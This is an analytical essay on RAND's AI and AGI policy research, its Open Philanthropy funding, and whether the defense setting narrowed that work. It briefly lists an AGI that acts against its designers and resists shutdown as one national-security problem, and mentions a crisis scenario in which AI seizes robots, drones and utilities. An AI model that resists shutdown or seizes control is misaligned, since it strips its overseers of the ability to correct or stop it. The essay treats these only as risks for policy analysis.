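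Other technology donors have funded government work more directly than Open Philanthropy did with its gifts to RAND. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had also invested heavily in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to Schmidt's, and the comparison is fair for Horizon, which also pays people who work in government. A gift to RAND is less direct, because RAND's staff have to persuade officials who do not work for them.

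### Which kind of influence is most likely?

Matheny and RAND's other leaders had evidently reached views similar to Open Philanthropy's before it gave RAND any money, and this explains most of what happened. In 2007 Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and he testified to the Senate about AI the month before the first gift. Alstott's licensing plan was circulating by April 19, 2023, too early for that month's gift to have paid for much of the work. Two days before Alstott's email, Muehlhauser had published his own list of policy ideas, which also included licenses.

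Defenders of the gifts can therefore reasonably say that Open Philanthropy did what donors often do and supported people who already agreed with it. This is a strong answer to the charge that it bought RAND's opinions, but a weaker answer to the employees at the October meeting, because the gifts did affect RAND's choice of topics. They did so mainly by letting Matheny, RAND's president, act on priorities he already had, which made his concerns a much larger part of RAND's work than federal clients would probably have paid for.

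The evidence on staff is suggestive. VentureBeat found that all five people who wrote the interim weights report, including Matheny, had strong connections to effective altruism. Nevo said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. That explanation was plausible in 2023, when RAND needed experts quickly, but it would be weaker for hiring today because many more people now work on the subject. RAND has put former Pentagon and State Department officials in charge of the division that does this work.

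There is little evidence that researchers changed their findings to win another gift. They had a motive, since the gifts came in short installments, but Open Philanthropy kept giving after RAND's inconvenient 2024 result on chatbots and biological attacks. Neither Politico nor Cruz identifies a study that RAND altered or withheld. Researchers could still have censored themselves without leaving such evidence, particularly in a small program that would struggle to replace the money. RAND's other funders include the Charles Koch Foundation, which has a very different political outlook, but that does not help an AI researcher whose project depends on donors worried about catastrophe.

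A change of president at RAND would be a useful test of its independence. Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money after Matheny left, but CSET would have focused on security and technology under any director. RAND's next president could prefer to spend discretionary gifts on housing or health care. Open Philanthropy would then have to either trust that person's judgment or name the subjects it wanted RAND to study.

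## Did the defense setting narrow the work on AI risk?

RAND's AI researchers work among colleagues who mostly study wars, weapons and rival states, and they want to be heard by officials with the same focus. This could narrow their research even without pressure from a donor. The worry is that defense institutions treat problems as contests between states, and that people who study AI risk there will come to do the same. They would then favor US advantage, secrecy and control of rivals, and neglect restraint, public oversight and harms outside security.

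The argument can fail at several points. An analyst can look at AI from the US government's perspective without thinking that China is the main danger, or can fear China without wanting to race it. RAND's papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the best public test of the argument because they give advice on strategy, where a defense outlook should be easiest to see.

### Does RAND see AGI as a contest between states?

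RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 and later turned it into a center. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the initiative's main question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges.

In February 2025 they published a paper on the problems AGI could create for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented all five to a Senate subcommittee the next month:

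1. A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its rival unable to strike back.
2. Countries that put AGI to good use might gain power over the rest, even if they did not invent it.
3. AGI might guide people with no expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. An AGI might act on its own, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to shut it down.
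5. The race might itself cause a war, because states act on what they believe about a rival's progress and may be wrong.

Wonder weapons, shifts in power and the risk of war all involve rivalry between states. But an amateur with expert guidance, or an AI that nobody can shut down, would threaten China as well as the United States.

RAND's crisis exercises have a similar range. RAND describes one scenario in which AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. An *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. They had 119 participants, some of them senior officials. However, every exercise in the series presents its scenario as a crisis for US national or economic security, according to an earlier *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).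 Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, so the participants consider each disaster from inside the US government.

RAND's researchers therefore don't reduce AI risk to a contest between states, but they usually ask what the US government should do about it. One exception, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), looks beyond US interests and calls for a European preparedness plan, though it is still addressed to governments.

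### Do the papers favor winning the race?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else. Mitre told RAND that such a program makes sense if the only concern is keeping the United States ahead, but that it might spur China to race and make the world less stable.

He had a similar objection to a moratorium. Stopping development until people were certain they could control the technology would address the danger of a rogue AI. But China or another country might then get ahead and perhaps turn AI into a weapon.

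Mitre described a pause that China might not observe, so this is less evenhanded than it sounds. A pause that both countries kept and could verify would not give China the lead. Such a pause may be impossible to negotiate, but that is a separate objection.

Other RAND researchers have modeled the two countries' choices together. RAND calls its model "mathematically neutral" and bases it on a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and the perceived risks of haste. In its newsletter, RAND compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that its researchers developed in the 1950s.

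A simple version with invented numbers shows how much depends on the perceived risk. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now subtract from any country that accelerates a cost, c, for the accidents it expects its own haste to cause:

- If c is less than 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
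- If c is between 1 and 2, each does better by copying the other, so a trustworthy agreement to slow down could hold.
- If c is more than 2, each does better by slowing down, even alone.

In this version, research showing that haste is dangerous can encourage restraint as much as a treaty can. Such models tend to leave out workers, voters and other countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the two main players, so these groups matter only if the two governments take them into account.

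RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examines what each of the five problems would lead the two governments to do. It predicts competition over wonder weapons and shifts in power, and possibly a first strike by a country that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. On amateurs with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act independently, it finds reasons only for cooperation. The paper suggests building on a November 2024 agreement between the countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

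They also describe Beijing's view that Washington wants to contain China and slow its technological progress. They still use the US national interest as their test, but they argue that an AI crisis no one can control would serve neither country. They think cooperation will take deliberate diplomacy. Their proposals for restraint mainly concern military uses of AI, and they do not argue for slowing AI research in general.

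Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go furthest in putting survival before victory. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that neither side gains much by attacking. They present this as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it. On a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compared the path to AGI to shooting river rapids, where getting through alive is a large part of the task.

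The comparison also assumes, as Mueller said, that the technology has great momentum of its own and that government can do little to influence it. If so, there is not much point in studying a slowdown. But two months after the paper appeared, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which suggests that Washington can restrain AI companies more than the river metaphor implies.

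The widest disagreement is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

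In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He argues that nobody could test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems. He worries more about small groups obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Mitre and Predd, who had put wonder weapons first on their own list, helped edit the book that published this challenge to the idea. Brundage makes the strongest case for restraint in these papers. He calls for minimum standards and ways to verify them, but does not propose a halt.

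### What does the competitive view look like?

In *A New Age of Nations*, published by RAND in January 2026, Michael Mazarr asks which countries will gain power from AI. He told RAND (2026) that this depends more on society than on technology. French scientists were as inventive as British ones during the Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more investors, engineers and entrepreneurs who could put inventions to use. Britain also spent decades reforming child labor, working conditions and politics.

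Mazarr builds on a study, done for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, of what would give one side the advantage in a long US-China competition. Its seven factors included national ambition, a society's ability to learn, and opportunities for all its people. Social harms fit into this competitive argument, since discrimination wastes talent and weakens the country. But the argument supports reform only where reform strengthens the country, so it gives little reason to help, say, a few thousand elderly people who lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm.

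*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for safety. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents that fall well short of catastrophe, and says countries should maximize the benefits of AI minus the damage. Suppose two countries each gain 100 units a year from advanced AI. The leader loses 40 a year to accidents, while the other starts two years later but loses only 20. The leader then nets 60 a year and the latecomer 80, so the latecomer moves ahead eight years after the leader started.

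This argument is a good way to interest a defense official in safety. Jackson says safety researchers rarely make it and calls that a missed opportunity. It works best when the country that pays for precautions also avoids the damage, and is weaker when the damage falls on foreigners or future generations. Jackson also sets aside who within a country gains and who loses, which is central to many disputes about AI.

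Another RAND author, Cibralic (2026), addresses the tension directly in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, which applies a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to US strategy on AI. Some reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering because it is bad. Others depend on a person's role, such as an official's duty to protect their own country. A precaution that burdens Americans slightly and saves many people abroad would bring the two kinds of reason into conflict. RAND published the paper, which is some evidence that its researchers do not treat national advantage as the only goal.

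### Secrecy and control of rivals

RAND's study of model weights gives some support to the worry about secrecy. In it, RAND advised companies to restrict access to the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers how government might take more control of AI development, cites the study as evidence that companies may be unable to stop determined states without official help. RAND's security research can therefore be used to argue for moving AI into government hands, where outsiders would find it harder to examine.

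But the same protections reduce the risk that terrorists or careless developers will obtain a dangerous model, and several of RAND's authors want more openness between rivals. Kreps wants a more transparent race. In the same collection, Mueller considers both hiding AGI facilities from attack and reassuring a rival through openness and technology sharing.

The best-known aggressive proposal of 2025 for controlling rivals came from outside the defense research institutions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction" with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under this plan, a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the plan for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

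A later essay, RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the doctrine profoundly destabilizing and gives their main objections to it. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no clear point at which to attack.

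In this dispute, the people with a defense background were more cautious than an AI safety researcher and his coauthors. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, drew a similar lesson from that work, saying that in a crisis "time is an asset". The dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that a defense setting always makes people more aggressive, though one case can't show that defense analysts are generally more restrained.

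Organizations other than RAND also use the language of national security. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* uses it to oppose a race. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, does the same when it describes the proposed Manhattan Project as a threat to US national security. Anyone who wants to persuade Washington has a reason to write this way.

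### What is missing?

RAND does study law and public accountability. Jackson's bibliography includes RAND reports on legal liability for AI, the European Union's AI Act, insurance against cyber catastrophes and emergency plans for loss of control. It also lists a crisis exercise on business and civil society. Chorev told RAND that AI is more than a national security capability and affects jobs and the foundations of democracy.

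Public control gets less attention in the AGI strategy papers. In the Pennsylvania collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. This is a form of restraint, but governments and firms would run it, and citizens would have little say. Established companies could also use the cartel's standards to exclude competitors.

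*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) comes closer to the subject. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that people will benefit from AI only if humans keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. In a 2026 piece with the same title, a center at Fudan University in Shanghai praises the paper for its insights into global governance. Some Chinese academics evidently did not see it as a plan for American dominance.

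Mitre and Predd's list of five problems covers enemies, amateurs, runaway machines and war, but its most serious gap is that it leaves out a government using AGI against its own people. An administration could, for example, use AI to watch its opponents or to do work that soldiers and civil servants might refuse to do. This is an awkward subject for an institution whose largest clients are the US military and security agencies. Mitre and Predd may also have left it out simply because they set out to list national security problems, and political scientists would normally treat this one as a problem of democracy. In that case, the defense setting would still have narrowed the work.

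### Who paid for the papers?

| Work | View of the race | Funding on record |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre on the five problems | Warns against pursuing one goal at the expense of the others | Testimony names no funder |
| RAND on US-China incentives | Compete, but cooperate on shared dangers | Not established |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Avoid disaster first | Not established |
| Mazarr, as described to RAND | Social strength decides who gains | Not established; earlier study was for the Office of Net Assessment |
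| Kreps and colleagues | Authors disagree | RAND's own income and gifts from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and six other sources |
| Jackson | Manage risk to gain advantage | RAND's own income and gifts from Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and five other sources |

RAND numbers Mazarr's paper and the original paper by Mitre and Predd as parts of the same project, so they probably had the same funding. The other two papers without a known funder cover the AGI program's subject, and its donors may have funded them too. If so, most of this work shows what defense analysts write when donors fund them, and is much weaker evidence of what they write for the Pentagon.

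### What published papers cannot show

Outsiders can't know how many of RAND's classified war games involve AI, or whether the players in them practice restraint or look for ways to win. So RAND's published work could be balanced even if its classified work is mainly about military advantage.

Mitre's advice to the senators hints at the difference. In the recorded version, he urged the government to look for military uses of AI and "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". He also advised it to plan for loss of control and for a surprise Chinese lead. A country has to understand a possible weapon to defend against it, so he was not necessarily calling for the government to build one. But a search for such weapons could add to the instability that was fifth on his list, and most of the search would probably happen in secret.

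If researchers avoided work that might offend clients, they would leave even less evidence. The Army's rules protect reports that criticize the Army, but they don't help if no one proposes the project in the first place. A researcher who thinks the Pentagon is using AI recklessly might write about the general danger and leave out the particular program. None of RAND's critics has documented such a case, but the incentive exists because the Pentagon's latest contract with RAND is worth many times what Open Philanthropy has given for AI.

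RAND's reluctance to campaign is easier to see. The Future of Life Institute can call the race to AGI "a suicide race" and ask the public to oppose it, while RAND usually publishes the arguments on both sides and leaves the choice to officials. Most of the papers discussed here belong to a series for individual experts' perspectives, so even a forceful paper does not commit RAND to a position.

Officials may trust RAND more because it gives the cases for a pause and a race equal treatment. But if the case for a pause is much stronger, equal treatment makes it look weaker than it is. The case for a race may instead be much stronger, and a campaign group would be slower than RAND to notice that its cause was mistaken.

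### The Cold War precedent

Chorev says his division takes much of its inspiration from RAND's early years, when nobody yet understood what nuclear weapons would mean for strategy. Frelinger and Mueller took the word "rideout" from that period, when it described forces strong enough to absorb a nuclear attack without leaders having to respond at once. They want AI to go through a transition like the one from the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both could be fairly sure of surviving one.

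RAND contributed to that change. In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues asked instead whether the bombers would survive a Soviet attack. They recommended keeping them in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling. Later in the decade, Fred Iklé led a RAND study of accidental and unauthorized nuclear explosions. The study helped persuade officials to put locks on the weapons.

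These studies give defenders of the AI program a strong precedent. The military paid for research that made its weapons less likely to start a war by accident, and RAND's researchers found a better question than the one their client had asked. RAND's researchers were also free to do basic research. According to Schneider, Wohlstetter said this freedom attracted him, and he was shocked to find RAND publishing work on geometry.

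Critics can point out that Wohlstetter and Iklé, in the same period, made the nuclear standoff safer but took it as given. RAND's strategists also relied on their client's information. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans there, later recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, US intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful.

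RAND's early staff were sincerely afraid. Matheny told Schneider that some of them turned down a pension because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. He sees the same urgency in RAND's AI and biosecurity researchers today. Urgency can produce excellent work, but in the 1950s it also made an exaggerated threat easier to believe. RAND's current warnings about misjudging China's progress suggest that some of its researchers have learned from that mistake.

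Ellsberg's case also shows how much secrecy can hide. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that he had copied from the set kept at RAND. Because one researcher broke the rules, the public learned how far officials' private views differed from their public statements.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits for both sides. Governments owned the weapons, so RAND could make them safer by persuading a few officials. Chorev acknowledges that governments do not control AI this way. Companies build most of it, and anyone can download some models for free. RAND's old method of advising a powerful client from the inside may therefore achieve less with AI.

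### Would another institution have done better?

Open Philanthropy could have given more of its money to organizations other than RAND. CSET is part of a university. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defense think tank that runs no federal research centers. MITRE, a nonprofit like RAND, runs several, mostly for engineering and technical advice. METR tests AI models and has no defense sponsor.

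| Institution | Clearances | Freedom to publish | Freedom to advocate | Speed | Depends mainly on | Documented Open Philanthropy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Many staff | High for donor-funded work; sponsors check FFRDC reports | Recommends policies but rarely campaigns | Slow for full reports | Federal agencies | $56 million since 2023 |
| CSET | Some staff | High | Similar to RAND | Fairly fast | Donors, especially one | $105.25 million, 2019–2021 |
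| CNAS | Some staff | High | Greater than RAND's | Fast | Foundations, companies and governments | At least $116,744 |
| MITRE | Many staff | Lower; sponsors must clear much of its work | Low | Varies by sponsor | Federal agencies | Not established |
| METR | Unnecessary for most of its work | High, except for developers' secrets | Moderate | Fast | Donors for money, AI companies for access | Not established |

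These are rough judgments, and the CNAS figure is a minimum because it leaves out the outreach for Richard Danzig's report. METR did not name Open Philanthropy among Canary's donors.

MITRE would have had most of RAND's disadvantages and fewer of its benefits for this purpose. Its staff have clearances and technical skill, but it depends even more on federal sponsors and has less of a tradition of publishing independent work on strategy. A donor who wanted to help an agency build a secure testing system might choose MITRE, but one who wanted a public argument about whether to race China would do better with RAND.

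CSET and CNAS can publish quickly and criticize the Pentagon without putting a research center's contract at risk. But CSET depends on one donor, and CNAS depends partly on companies and governments with an interest in defense policy. Working through either would have kept the national security outlook, since both exist to study security. CNAS staff have also argued about AGI in much the same terms as RAND. In an article that CNAS promoted, The Dispatch (2025) noted that proposals ranged from a Manhattan Project to military preemption, and called for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

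METR is the least tied to the government, but it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and the companies can attach conditions. Its main subject is also narrower than RAND's. A test can show that a model can work unsupervised for many hours, but not whether the United States should negotiate with China about it.

RAND's slow publishing is a handicap in this field. Its full report on model weights came out months after the interim version, and developers had released new models by then. Mitre and Predd started an online newsletter partly to share ideas faster than RAND's formal reports allow. The newsletter supplements RAND's reviewed research, so its posts deserve less weight.

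RAND was a sensible choice for advice on war between AI powers or the theft of models, and it has security clearances that CSET and METR would struggle to match. But a law school or a civil liberties group would have fewer reasons than RAND to avoid research on how citizens could control a government armed with AGI. A funder can support both kinds of institution, but grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS all go to people who approach AI first as a security issue.
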